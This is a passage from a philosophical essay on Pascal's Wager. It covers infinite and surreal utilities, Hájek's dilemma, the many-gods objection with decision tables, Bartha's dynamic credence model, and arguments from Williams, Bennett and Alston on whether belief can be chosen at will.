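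Roy Sorensen objected that Schlesinger's rule is ad hoc because it lacks the kind of foundation that supports maximising expected utility. The objection has some force, but the rule was not invented for this problem. Bartha (2007) points out in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* that decision theory already includes it for finite prizes, as an axiom called the better-chances condition. Under this axiom, if two gambles offer the same two prizes, one should prefer the gamble with the better chance of the better prize. Giving salvation a utility of ∞ violates the axiom because it makes a 1% chance as good as a 99% chance. On this view, the tie is a flaw in using ∞ as a utility, and Schlesinger's rule restores the preference for the better chance.

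Adding the rule creates a problem, though, because it changes the options. Hájek and Jackson ask which act maximises the chance of wagering for God. It might be trying to wager, intending to, or something else, and none of these is a row in Pascal's table. The rule is also very demanding. Joshua Golding's version requires people to maximise their probability of the infinite reward, whatever finite values are at stake. If a second hour of prayer each day raised someone's chance by one in a billion, she would have to spend that hour praying, and give up her job if it got in the way.

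Schlesinger's rule also doesn't break every tie. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) describe three coin flips that all pay ∞ on heads. On tails, the first pays nothing, the second pays 10,000, and the third costs 10,000. The second flip is the best and the third the worst, because they differ only in what happens on tails. But each has an expected utility of ∞ and the same chance of the infinite prize, so neither expected utility nor Schlesinger's rule can rank them.

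### Four ways to make a smaller chance count for less

Several philosophers have therefore tried to replace ∞ with a value that avoids this problem. Hájek sets two requirements. The reward must outweigh every finite consideration, so that the exact credence in God doesn't matter, and a strategy with a smaller chance of leading to wagering must have a smaller expected utility. Jackson and Rogers support the second requirement with an example of two equally happy heavens that both last for ever. You have a 0.000001 chance of reaching one and a 0.999999 chance of reaching the other, and you will be annihilated if you fail. Nobody would be indifferent between these options. A very large finite reward would meet the second requirement, but the four proposals below try to keep the reward infinite in some sense.

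The mathematician John Conway invented the surreal numbers, a system that contains all the ordinary numbers together with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. He built it in stages. Each new number is made from two sets of numbers already built, and it is larger than everything in the left set and smaller than everything in the right set. With nothing in either set, the result is 0. With 0 on the left and nothing on the right, it is 1, and the reverse gives −1. After infinitely many stages, putting all the whole numbers on the left and nothing on the right gives ω (omega), which is larger than every whole number. Later stages produce ω + 1, ω − 1, ω/2 and ω².

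The ordinary rules of arithmetic hold for all these numbers. Two halves of ω add up to ω, each half is positive, and adding a positive number always gives something larger, so half of ω is less than ω. This argument fails for ∞, because ∞ + ∞ is ∞. Half of ω is still infinite. If it were smaller than some whole number *n*, then ω would be smaller than 2*n*, but ω is larger than every whole number.

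We can repeat the coin toss with ω in place of ∞. Suppose her credence that God exists is 0.01, a believer's earthly life is worth 50 and an unbeliever's is worth 100.

- Wagering for God is worth (0.01 × ω) + (0.99 × 50) = 0.01ω + 49.5.
- Wagering against God is worth 100.
- Tossing the coin is worth half of each, 0.005ω + 74.75.

Wagering outright is worth 0.005ω − 25.25 more than the coin toss, an infinite difference. Tossing the coin halves her expected cost of belief, but that saving is finite, while the value lost by halving her chance of heaven is infinite. The million-ticket lottery also has an infinite value, but a much smaller one. Chen and Rubio's three flips are also ranked correctly, at 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000.

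Replacing ∞ with ω also removes the conflict with continuity, provided that chances can be infinitely small. A 1/ω chance of winning ω is worth 1, so some gamble on salvation is exactly as good as a dollar. Chen and Rubio prove that expected surreal utility represents an agent's preferences over a finite set of prospects if those preferences meet the usual axioms, adapted to surreal numbers. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, had already proved a similar theorem for the hyperreals, another number system with infinite members.

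Duff's point still applies when the reward is the surreal number ω. Having a beer still has an infinite expected utility, though one smaller than that of wagering. Hájek thinks a defender of the wager could accept this, since the order of preference is right. But she would then have to choose between everyday acts by tiny differences in their chance of leading her to God. If tea is slightly likelier than coffee to do so, she should drink tea, however much she prefers coffee. Her other preferences matter only when two acts give exactly the same chance, whereas with ∞ as the reward she had no reason to choose one act over another.

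Hájek's second proposal gives each outcome two scores, one for earthly value and one for heavenly value. Salvation has a heavenly value of 1, and every other outcome has 0. The act with the higher expected heavenly value is better, and earthly value only breaks ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter and then by their second. Antoine Arnauld, Pascal's ally at Port-Royal, took a similar view when he wrote that no temporal advantage could equal salvation. In the example, wagering has an expected heavenly value of 0.01 and the coin toss has 0.005, so wagering is better even though the coin toss has a higher earthly score.

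The third proposal treats salvation as a finite pleasure that lasts for ever, and compares options by their long-run average utility. Hájek's illustration is a bottomless cup of coffee, worth 1 unit of utility per unit of time, and a bottomless glass of cognac, worth 2. Both add up to ∞ over an endless life, but the cognac is clearly better. The long-run average is the total utility so far divided by the time that has passed, as that time grows without limit. It is 1 for the coffee and 2 for the cognac. If heaven averages 1 and death is followed by nothing, then wagering scores 0.01, tossing the coin 0.005 and wagering against God 0.

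The method works only if she does not discount the future, since a steep enough discount makes even an endless pleasure add up to a finite total. It also can't help anyone choose between seventy happy years followed by nothing and seventy miserable ones, since both average 0. Jackson and Rogers use a similar method. They multiply each prospect's total by the chance of getting it, compare the results over longer and longer periods, and take the ratio that they settle towards. Tossing a coin halves the figure for wagering, so wagering outright always ranks higher.

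Bartha replaces the utility of a single outcome with a relative utility, which measures how good one outcome is compared with a second, starting from a baseline outcome that is no better than either. Suppose the baseline is staying at home, and a weekend away is exactly as good to you as an even chance of a week away or staying at home. The weekend then has a utility of ½ relative to the week. An outcome is infinitely good relative to another if you would give up the second for any chance of the first, however small. This definition uses only preferences between gambles and needs no infinite numbers.

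Bartha's rule is to maximise expected utility relative to the best possible outcome. In Pascal's table that outcome is salvation, which has a utility of 1 relative to itself, while the other three outcomes have 0. Wagering therefore has an expected relative utility equal to the credence in God, 0.01, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has half that. This gives Schlesinger's rule the foundation that Sorensen wanted, and it keeps all the standard axioms except continuity. Jordan Howard Sobel had objected that an earlier scheme of this sort gives all earthly goods the same score of 0. Bartha answers that measuring earthly goods relative to one another recovers the differences between them.

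| How the reward counts | Wager for God | Toss a coin | Wager against God |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 100 |
| Surreal number ω | 0.01ω + 49.5 | 0.005ω + 74.75 | 100 |
| Heavenly value first, then earthly | 0.01, then 50 | 0.005, then 75 | 0, then 100 |
| Long-run average | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Relative to salvation | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |

In the standard version of the wager, salvation has infinite utility, so a person should prefer any chance of it to any earthly good. In Bartha's version, calling salvation infinitely good just means that she has that preference. The challenge for Pascal, Bartha writes, is therefore to show that his own preferences are rational, and persuading other people is a different matter. An unbeliever who would not trade everything she has for a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven doesn't value heaven in the way the argument requires, but she has made no mistake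 in her calculations.

### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek makes the argument valid, but objects that none of his repairs fits Pascal's idea of salvation. Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation ("If you gain, you gain all"), and just before the wager he wrote that adding one to infinity does not increase it. This is true of ∞, since ∞ + 1 = ∞, but not of Hájek's replacements. If salvation is worth ω, then ω + 1 is better, and ω² is as much better than ω as ω is than 1. If heaven averages 1 unit of utility, it could have averaged 2. And if there are two kinds of value, there could have been a third that takes priority over both, and any amount of it would outweigh salvation.

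Pascal therefore needs a reward that nothing can improve but whose expected value falls when the chance of receiving it falls. Hájek thinks this is impossible, because multiplication and addition are so closely connected. Let *S* be the value of the reward, and suppose that doubling it adds nothing, so that *S* + *S* = *S*. Halving both sides gives *S* = ½*S*. A half chance of the reward is then worth as much as the reward itself, so the coin toss ties with wagering again. If a lower chance does reduce the expected value, then something better than salvation is conceivable.

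Hájek considers the reply that human beings may have a limited capacity for happiness. Salvation could then fill that capacity, and a larger reward would make no difference to us. He answers that God could have given us a larger capacity, so the problem remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two similar replies. Michael Rota suggests that salvation may be the best thing possible for human beings as they are, even if we can conceive of something greater. Sylvia Wenmackers points out that a larger number can exist without there being a reward of that size. Her reply seems to me the stronger, because a scale can extend past the highest value that the thing it measures can reach, as a thermometer's can extend past the boiling point of water.

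Jackson and Rogers accept that Hájek may be right about Pascal but deny that this undermines the wager. They assume that a finite being can enjoy only a finite amount of happiness at any moment, though for an infinite time. If God could have made beings with a greater capacity, they say, that is a problem for Pascal's theology and not for the wager. We must reject either the claim that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance or the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. They find the first claim much more plausible, and it is hard to disagree. Chen and Rubio also do not dispute Hájek's reading of Pascal, but they doubt that the view he attributes to Pascal is rational. If nothing can improve salvation, then salvation with an apple is no better than salvation without one, even for someone who likes apples.

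Herzberg constructs what Hájek thought impossible. He starts with the ordinary numbers and adds a largest value, *I*, for salvation, and a value *qI* for every chance *q* of salvation between 0 and 1. Each new value is greater than every ordinary number, a higher chance always has a higher value, and adding an ordinary number to a new value changes nothing. The apple therefore adds nothing to salvation, as Pascal would want, while the coin toss is worth 0.005*I* and wagering is worth 0.01*I*. The proof that *S* = ½*S* does not work here because Herzberg leaves *I* + *I* undefined, as there is no such thing as two salvations.

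The construction is consistent, so Hájek's claim that no such value exists was too strong. But adding an ordinary number to the value of a chance of salvation leaves it unchanged, just as it does for salvation itself. Chen and Rubio's three coin flips are therefore all worth 0.5*I*, and the flip that costs 10,000 on tails is again as good as the one that pays 10,000. Herzberg's theorem justifying the use of these values covers only people who are indifferent between all outcomes other than salvation, so a long happy life without God must be no better to them than a short wretched one. He describes this as an orthodox religious view, but few of the unbelievers Pascal was addressing would share it. Herzberg also doubts that salvation is beyond improvement, since a saved person would presumably be happier if the people she loves were saved too.

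Bartha claims that his method escapes the dilemma because it never assigns salvation a number that something else could exceed. Relative to any earthly good, salvation's utility is ∞, and ∞ + 1 is still ∞. Relative to salvation, the coin toss has half the utility of wagering. Someone could still ask why no outcome could be infinitely better than salvation. Bartha replies that his method leaves this open, so a Pascalian can consistently hold that none is. This is probably the best answer on Hájek's own terms, because Hájek demanded a way to represent the belief that salvation is unsurpassable, which does not require proving the belief true.

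Hájek and Jackson describe another version that Hájek has since offered. Salvation keeps its value of ∞, so nothing can improve it, and damnation is worth −∞. A coin toss then mixes a chance of ∞ with a chance of −∞, and since ∞ − ∞ is undefined, the toss no longer ties with wagering. Hájek and Jackson note that this conflicts with what Pascal says about God's justice, which was their reason for keeping the unbeliever's fate finite in the standard table. Duff's point is also a problem for this version, because if nobody can be certain that she will never come to believe, nobody who wagers can be certain that she will never stop. Her resolution to wager then carries some chance of damnation, so its expected utility is undefined too.

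## Rival gods and the full list of possibilities

The repairs to the infinite reward all assume that only Pascal's God could give it. Pascal's two columns cover every possibility, but the second, in which his God does not exist, is too broad. There might be no god at all, or there might be another god who rewards or punishes people for taking holy water and having masses said. The finite entries in that column are correct only if none of the possibilities it covers could bring anyone an infinite gain or loss.

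Diderot wrote in the additions to his *Philosophical Thoughts* that an imam could argue just as Pascal does, and Voltaire raised the same difficulty (Pasternack 2012, *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*). In 1982 J. L. Mackie, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that if only one church can save people, it may not be Rome's but that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile had already shown in 1966 that the possibilities are not limited to real religions. For every real number *x*, he said, we can consider a god who would rather contemplate *x* than do anything else. Later writers added gods who save only people who step on exactly one crack in the pavement, or who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines.

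Most of these gods don't threaten Pascal's argument. As Hájek explains in the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rival god matters only if his reward is infinite, which seems to exclude Kali and Odin. Salvation must also depend on believing the right details. If Cargile's gods would save any sincere believer, whatever number the believer had in mind, their tastes in numbers would not matter. The rival source of reward need not be a god, though. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggested undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

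### How the missing columns treat the person who wagers

Diderot had in mind gods who reward only their own followers. Suppose you give some credence to a god who saves only Christians and some to a god who saves only Muslims, and that each would annihilate everyone else. If the reward is infinite, both religions have infinite expected utility, and the wager gives no reason to prefer one to the other. But Duncan points out in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack's essay has the same title) that unbelief still has only a finite value. So far, the imam's argument weakens the case for Catholicism in particular but does not support atheism.

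The atheist's case would be stronger if gods punished the followers of rival gods more harshly than unbelievers. Jackson and Rogers discuss a worry that they credit to Homer Simpson, that by going to the wrong church we make the true god "madder and madder". Suppose that each god saves his own followers, damns the followers of other gods and annihilates unbelievers. Count salvation as 1, damnation as −1 and annihilation as 0, and give each god a credence of 0.1. If there are two such gods, worshipping either is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, the same as worshipping neither. If there are three, worshipping any one of them is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so it is better to worship none.

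A hostile god is worse still for the wagerer, because he punishes people for making the bet. William James thought that God might refuse the infinite reward to people who try to believe for Pascal's mercenary reasons. Michael Martin imagined a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. Duncan imagines a god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. He reports that Jordan found the first use of such a god against Pascal in an 1898 essay by Leslie Stephen. Duncan also quotes David Hume, who wrote similarly that if God took offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics would deserve his indulgence.

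James's God is the least dangerous of these to the wager. He objects to self-interest as a motive for belief, but Pascal expected his regimen of masses and holy water to end in sincere faith, so a person who began out of self-interest might still satisfy this God, while nobody who wagers can satisfy Martin's God.

Pasternack tries to exclude gods who forbid wagering. He argues that a person who bets on such a god breaks the god's rule by betting, so no sincere wagerer can choose him. That is true, but the god might still exist. The unbeliever can give that possibility some credence without worshipping the god or believing in him, and if he exists, the people who wagered on Pascal's God lose.

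Other gods would treat people the same however they bet. Nicholas Rescher considered a forgiving God who gives the infinite reward to everyone. If the reward is ∞, any positive credence in this God makes the unbeliever's expected utility infinite too, so wagering has no advantage. If a smaller chance of the reward is worth less, as in the repaired versions of the wager, this God doesn't affect the advantage of wagering. Suppose your credence in him is 0.2 and your credence in a God who saves only wagerers is 0.05. Wagering gives you a 0.25 chance of salvation and not wagering gives you 0.2. The difference is 0.05, the same as it would be without the forgiving God. Pasternack calls a bet on the universal saviour "a wasted bet", since he would save you anyway.

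Predestination cancels out in the same way if God has chosen whom to save regardless of what they do. Mackie raised this possibility, which is especially awkward for Pascal because the Jansenists taught that nobody could earn grace. Franklin accepts that, on Pascal's own views, a wagerer may not be among the elect, while an unbeliever may be saved by a deathbed repentance. He thinks that wagering at most removes obstacles to grace, and he doubts that even this is compatible with strict Jansenism. If wagering raises the chance of salvation at all, the argument still works, though with a smaller advantage; otherwise, wagering has no advantage. A person might take her wish to wager as a sign that God has chosen her, but the wish would not affect whether he had.

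### Three gods in one table

Chen and Rubio put a god of each kind into one decision table. Zeus saves his own followers and damns everyone else. Athena saves everybody. Apollo saves atheists and damns the religious, including people who worship him. Chen and Rubio concede that nobody believes in a god like Apollo, and they call religions of his type "Silly Theism." They assign salvation the surreal number ω, damnation −ω, and an ordinary life with no afterlife 100.

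| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Worship Athena | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Worship Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Worship nobody | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

If the table used ∞ instead of ω, every row would contain ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so the options could not be ranked. With ω, the sums are defined. Suppose one person has credences of 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god. For her, worshipping Zeus is worth 0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + (0.1 × 100), which is 0.7ω + 10. A second person has credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 in the same order.

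| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | 0.7ω + 10 | 0.1ω + 50 |
| Worship Athena or Apollo | −0.3ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 50 |
| Worship nobody | −0.1ω + 10 | 0.3ω + 50 |

The first person should worship Zeus. The second should be an atheist because she thinks Apollo is twice as likely as Zeus, not because she is more confident that there is no god. The last column adds 50 to each of her options, and Athena's column adds 0.2ω to each. Only Zeus and Apollo treat the worshipper of Zeus differently from the atheist, and worshipping Zeus is better by 2ω × (credence in Zeus − credence in Apollo). Someone who is 97% sure that there is no god, and who gives Zeus 2% and Apollo 1%, should still worship Zeus.

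These results depend on the gods' rewards being the same size. Surreal numbers include infinities larger than any multiple of ω, and Chen and Rubio also consider a table in which Apollo's reward is the largest. The first person should then be an atheist, even though she still thinks Zeus is five times as likely as Apollo. Anyone who gives the largest promised reward an ordinary positive credence should pursue it, so a sect could beat its rivals just by promising more.

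### Crossing out the extra columns

Defenders of Pascal have tried to exclude most of these gods. Jordan argues that we may ignore invented, "maximally implausible" gods, just as we ignore the logical possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge. In his view, the pavement-crack god belongs in that class because it has no "living tradition" behind it, whereas many generations of people as capable as we are have examined the established religions.

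Pasternack replies that people can be as capable as we are yet know much less. Newton was perhaps no cleverer than Aquinas, but he understood inertia, which undermines one of Aquinas's arguments for God. Every religion also begins without a tradition, so by Jordan's test the first Christians and the first Muslims ought to have rejected their own faiths. Universal salvation passes the test, because early Church Fathers such as Origen and some later Christian movements taught it.

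A larger difficulty is that the test does not rule out the god of Diderot's imam, whose tradition is over a thousand years old. Jordan accepts this and defends a more modest wager, for traditional theism in general over atheism. He attributes a two-step plan to Pascal, in which the wager draws people towards theism and the rest of the *Pensées* makes the case for Christianity. If several gods offer the reward, choosing one is better than choosing none, just as a hungry donkey between two equal bales of hay should eat one of them. This holds if the gods ignore or annihilate everyone but their own followers, but not if they hate wrong worship more than unbelief, or if a hostile god is likely enough.

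William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity instead. When several scientific theories fit the data equally well, we prefer the simplest, and they think the simplest god is an "absolutely perfect" one, because perfection implies all the other attributes that believers traditionally ascribe to God. If a god loves one particular number, we have to ask why he loves that one. This seems a fair reason to give Cargile's gods very low credences. But the wager also depends on whom a god saves, and perfection does not obviously imply saving only believers. Duncan argues that a morally perfect god would not deny people salvation for innocent beliefs. If he is right, simplicity favours a god like Athena, who makes no difference to the choice.

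Another weakness of Cargile's gods is their number. At most two gods can each have a credence of 1/2, at most three can each have 1/3, and so on, so only as many gods as there are whole numbers can have an ordinary positive credence. Cargile has one god for each real number, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers. A person who considers all of these gods must therefore give nearly all of them a credence of zero or an infinitely small one.

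Franklin would count only the possibilities that the person facing the choice takes seriously. Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear power plant do not consider every imaginable catastrophe, and an English court can convict someone whose innocence remains a remote possibility. Pascal was writing for "men of the world" in the Paris of 1660, and Franklin says that Catholicism and atheism were the only options they gave any credence. Saka answers that these readers knew about Judaism, Islam, Greek and Roman paganism, the religions of the New World and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined more.

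Franklin admits that Pascal left out an option his readers knew well. The Jesuits, whom Pascal had attacked in his *Provincial Letters*, held that good works done with a good intention might be enough for salvation, so a person who wagered against God could still receive the infinite reward. Pascal responded with ridicule. For a present-day reader, Franklin suggests a table with more columns and gives sample credences of 0.7 for materialist atheism, 0.1 for the parents' sect, 0.1 for a vague spirituality, 0.01 for Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and 0.005 for Mormonism. He thinks someone with these credences should investigate religions seriously, which is much less than Pascal asked for.

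He is surely right that nobody has to give a positive credence to everything a philosopher can describe. But he cannot reject a god merely for being improbable, since under the wager people should act on small chances when the prize is large enough. He can reject only a god that has nothing at all in its favour. Franklin allows that an invented god could earn a positive credence if someone found "a half-way reasonable argument" for him, and Duncan offers one for the god who rewards sceptics.

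### Letting the credences decide

When several gods remain possible, Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule tells people to maximise their chance of the reward, which may not mean betting on the likeliest god. Suppose that a jealous god has a credence of 0.04, and that two easy-going gods, with 0.03 each, would save each other's followers as well as their own. Betting on either easy-going god gives a 0.06 chance of salvation, compared with 0.04 for the jealous god.

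Punishments can make a difference too. Jackson and Rogers imagine a man, Peter, who divides his credence among eight highly simplified worldviews. The weight of each worldview in his decision is his credence in it multiplied by the difference between how its followers and everyone else would fare if it were true.

| Worldview | Credence | Follower, per year | Everyone else, per year | Credence × difference |
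|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal salvation | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | −20 | 0.9 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | −10 | 0.6 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | −10 | 0.6 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | −20 | 0.3 |

The other three have finite rewards. Atheism, with a credence of 0.5, is the best choice if Peter looks only a hundred years ahead. Buddhism is the best if he looks a hundred trillion years ahead, which is how long its afterlife lasts in the example. Over an endless future he should choose Islam, although he thinks universal salvation is almost seven times as likely. With other credences he would choose something else.

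Bartha (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, asks what happens to the credences of someone who takes Pascal's advice. Acting in ways that encourage belief should change her credences, and she then faces the wager again with the new ones. Bartha treats the wagers on different gods as competing for her belief, the way populations compete for survival in evolutionary game theory.

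Oppy (2018) explains the rule in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*. Salvation counts as 1 and everything else as 0, as in Bartha's earlier work on relative utility. In each round, the wagerer multiplies her credence in each god by the expected utility of wagering on him, then divides by the average expected utility of all the wagers, weighted by her credences.

Suppose she is choosing between a jealous god, who saves only those who wager on him, and a very nice god, who saves everybody, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Wagering on the jealous god is worth 1, because she is saved whichever god exists. Wagering on the nice god is worth 0.5, because she is saved only if he exists. The average is 0.75, so her new credence in the jealous god is 0.5 × 1/0.75 = 2/3. The next two rounds raise it to 6/7 and then to 42/43. Starting at 0.01, she would need about a hundred rounds to pass one half,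 but her credence would still approach 1.

Full credence in the jealous god is a *stable equilibrium*, which means that if her credences shift slightly away from it, the rule brings them back. Bartha also requires that they return to it when she adds a new god to the list. Oppy tries a list of thirteen possibilities, including gods who reward everyone except their own followers, gods who reward nobody, and no god at all, and finds that only full credence in the jealous god is stable. Since Pascal's God is jealous in this sense, the result seems to vindicate the wager.

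The model is much less impressive against Diderot's objection that an imam could reason the same way. With two jealous gods, wagering on each is worth the wagerer's credence in him. If she starts with 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other, her credence in the first rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, and approaches 1. If the starting figures are reversed, her credence in the other god approaches 1 instead. The model pushes a small initial lead towards certainty but gives no reason why either god should have that lead.

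Oppy raises another problem, the "jealous cartel", a group of gods each of whom saves anyone who wagers on any member. In his example, a cartel of two beats a single jealous god if the wagerer starts with equal credence in every god, and larger cartels win from a wider range of starting credences. He also considers a god who rewards people for virtuously refusing to wager. Refusing is not a bet on any god, so Bartha's rule doesn't apply to it.

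The model's treatment of the nice god shows a more basic fault. The wagerer ends up certain that he does not exist, though she has found no evidence against him, because he is so generous that betting on him gains her nothing. Oppy doubts that what people stand to gain can ever be reason enough to change what they think likely. Pascal's defenders have to think that it can, up to a point, but most people would stop well short of this certainty.

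In his essay, subtitled "A Defeat, Then a Resurrection", Duncan defeats the rival-gods objection and then revives it. In its ambitious form, the objection is that any credence in a god who favours sceptics, however tiny, makes unbelief as good a bet as belief, since both are then worth ∞. Duncan rejects this because probabilities must still matter when the prize is infinite, as Jackson and Rogers also argue with their two heavens. He therefore replaces ∞ with a finite number as large as the argument needs. Christian belief is then a better bet than unbelief if a god who saves only Christians is likelier than a god who saves only sceptics, however small the two credences are (0.00002 and 0.00001 would be enough).

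The revived objection is that nobody can tell which of these gods is likelier. The New Testament is evidence for the first and no scripture supports the second, but Duncan thinks the evidence is extremely weak, partly because the Gospels are inconsistent with one another and were written decades after the events they describe. He then argues that any god who saves only one party is morally suspect. Quinn had replied to this sort of complaint that God owes nobody infinite bliss. Duncan compares God to a teacher who owes her pupils no sweets but still wrongs a red-haired child by giving sweets to everyone else.

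This counts against both gods, but Duncan thinks it counts a little less against the one who saves sceptics. Pascal's argument is for people who lack sufficient evidence for God. In that situation the sceptic respects the evidence and the believer goes beyond it, so a god who prefers the sceptic at least rewards a virtue. Duncan concludes that this small moral advantage offsets the small scriptural one, and that no honest person can claim to see which is larger.

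He considers a god who saves all theists, which would be less arbitrary than saving only Christians. But the same moral objection applies, and there is little scriptural evidence for such a god, since scriptures describe gods who favour believers in those scriptures. He also considers morally imperfect gods, to whom the moral objection does not apply. The New Testament does not support them either, because no Christian thinks that God is imperfect.

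The weak point in Duncan's case is his assessment of scripture, which he admits he does not fully defend. Someone who finds the Gospels even moderately credible will think the Christian god likelier than the sceptics' god, and by Duncan's own reasoning should wager. But that person is relying on evidence for Christianity, and the wager was meant for people who had too little of it.

Chen and Rubio also conclude, from their table of three gods, that the wager is not "an end run around the evidence". If the rival gods' rewards and punishments are equal in size, the best bet depends on how likely the gods are relative to one another, which a person has to judge from the evidence. In their example, Theresa has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, each of whom offers his own followers an afterlife worth ω. No amount of money would persuade her to switch to Ra, but evidence that made Ra more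 likely than Odin might. Pascal can't offer such evidence and also hold that reason can decide nothing, because a person who cannot tell whether God exists is unlikely to know whether God is more probable than a god who rewards doubt.

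## Whether anyone can choose to believe

Even if the evidence favours one god, and a person who has weighed the rewards concludes that she ought to believe in him, she may find that she can't. Belief is *free* if she gives up nothing by believing, and it is *at will* if she can believe simply by deciding to. Neither implies the other. Someone who could believe at will might still have to give up time every Sunday for the rest of her life. Someone else might have nothing to lose by believing, because her family is devout and she already goes to church with them, and still be unable to do it. Pascal's opponent is also unable to believe at will, since he says that he is so made that he cannot believe.

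### Williams's argument

"Deciding to Believe", an essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams in *Problems of the Self*, gives the best-known argument against believing at will. Williams compares belief with blushing. You can make yourself blush by walking into an embarrassing situation, or by thinking of one, but you probably can't blush the way you hold your breath. If nobody can, that is just a fact about human bodies, and it is easy to imagine a creature that blushes at will. Williams thinks a creature that believes at will is harder to imagine.

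1. To believe something is to take it to be true.
2. If you could believe at will, you could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and you would know that you could.
3. Afterwards, you could not both hold the belief, as something you take to be true, and know that you had acquired it in this way.
4. So you could never know, of any belief you hold, that you had acquired it at will.
5. But if you had this power you would have to know that you had it, and you could not know that if you had to think, of every occasion when you used it, that you had not.

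Therefore nobody can believe at will.

Suppose someone pays you to believe that it rained in Lima last Tuesday, and you manage it by an act of will. That evening you ask yourself why you believe it. If you remember the payment, you realize that you would believe it even if Lima had been dry, and you stop believing it. If you have forgotten the payment, you assume that you read about the rain somewhere. Either way, you don't find yourself holding a belief that you know you chose.

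The last step is the weak one. Barbara Winters objected that a person might have the power to believe at will without knowing it. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, gives forgetting as a parallel. You know that you can forget things, though you can never identify a particular fact that you have forgotten and still don't remember. The handout also gives a reply, that forgetting is not an action and we ordinarily know what we can do from doing it.

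Jonathan Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, answers with a story about a community called Credam. Its members can sometimes will themselves to believe something if they already see some evidence for it. As soon as a Credamite succeeds, he forgets that he willed the belief. If a neighbour later tells him, he either refuses to believe the neighbour or, usually, loses the belief and then remembers having willed it. So every Credamite knows that he has this power, but he never knows that he used it to acquire a belief he still holds. If the story is coherent, step 5 is false.

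Bennett adds that the argument would prove too much. The belief about Lima collapses because you got it without evidence, and it would collapse for the same reason if a hypnotist had planted it. Yet Williams accepts that hypnotists can plant beliefs. Williams also argues that beliefs about the world must have a regular connection with what we perceive, but this argument has the same fault, since it is enough that most beliefs have that connection. Bennett still thinks that believing at will is impossible. He spends the rest of his paper looking for the reason and reports that he failed to find it.

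This doesn't help Pascal much, because his argument needs real people, not just those in the imagined Credam, to have the power to choose their beliefs. *Doxastic Voluntarism* (Boespflug and Jackson 2024) describes an argument by William Alston, who asked his readers whether they could start believing that the United States is still a British colony if somebody offered them $500 million. Alston was sure that he couldn't. An infinite prize would give him a stronger motive, but it wouldn't make him able to do it.

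Alston's example is easy because the evidence against it is overwhelming. Blake Roeber's is harder. You are walking towards a blurred road sign. From far off you should have no opinion about what it says, and from two feet away you should believe it says "Exit 15". Somewhere in between, he argues, your evidence supports believing and suspending judgement equally well, and there you can do either. Thomas Aquinas held a similar view of faith, in which the will, drawn by the good of eternal happiness, commands the intellect to assent. The fourteenth-century Dominican Robert Holcot replied that anyone who consults his own experience will find that he can't settle an open question by command.

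If Roeber is right, people can choose to believe in God when their evidence is already almost good enough. A person who gives God's existence one chance in a hundred is still far from that point.

### What Pascal recommends instead

Pascal tells his opponent to learn from people who "have been bound like you" and to copy their masses and holy water, rather than to believe by deciding to. He says this will weaken the passions, which are the opponent's "stumbling-blocks". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two instructions here, to act like a believer and to suppress the passions that get in the way, and notes that a person can follow both at will.

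Alston distinguished several degrees of control, which help to show how much Pascal is claiming. You can picture a pink elephant just by deciding to, and you can switch on a light if the electricity is working. You can learn an instrument over years, with a fair prospect of success. The weakest degree is influence, where you can make a result more likely without much assurance of achieving it. Boespflug and Jackson give the follower of Pascal's advice as the classic example of influence.

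Williams has no logical objection to such roundabout routes to belief, but he thinks some of them defeat themselves. He imagines a father whose son has almost certainly drowned, and a hypnotist who can make the father believe that the boy is alive. If the father wants his son to be alive, the hypnotist can't help him. If he only wants relief from his misery, the plan makes sense, though Williams calls it deeply irrational. Pascal's bettor is in a different position. Believing can't make God exist, just as hypnosis can't bring back the son, but if God does exist, believing may get her something she really wants and not merely the feeling of having it.

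She also has an easier job than the father. To keep his belief, he would have to get rid of every other belief that pointed to the drowning, and Williams suspects he would never finish. If Pascal is right that reason can decide nothing about God, she has no such evidence to get rid of.

A convert must still be able to keep her new belief while remembering how she acquired it. Winters, after rejecting Williams's argument, defended a more modest claim: you can't hold a belief while thinking that it arose, and persists, in a way that has nothing to do with its truth. A convert who saw the masses and holy water as a course of self-hypnosis would have to think this about her own belief. But Pascal's account of the passions lets her say that her old habits had stopped her from recognising the truth, and that the regimen removed them. An unbeliever watching the same change would say that she had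 talked herself into it. Whether it was wrong to do this to her own mind is a further question.

### Is believing an option at all?

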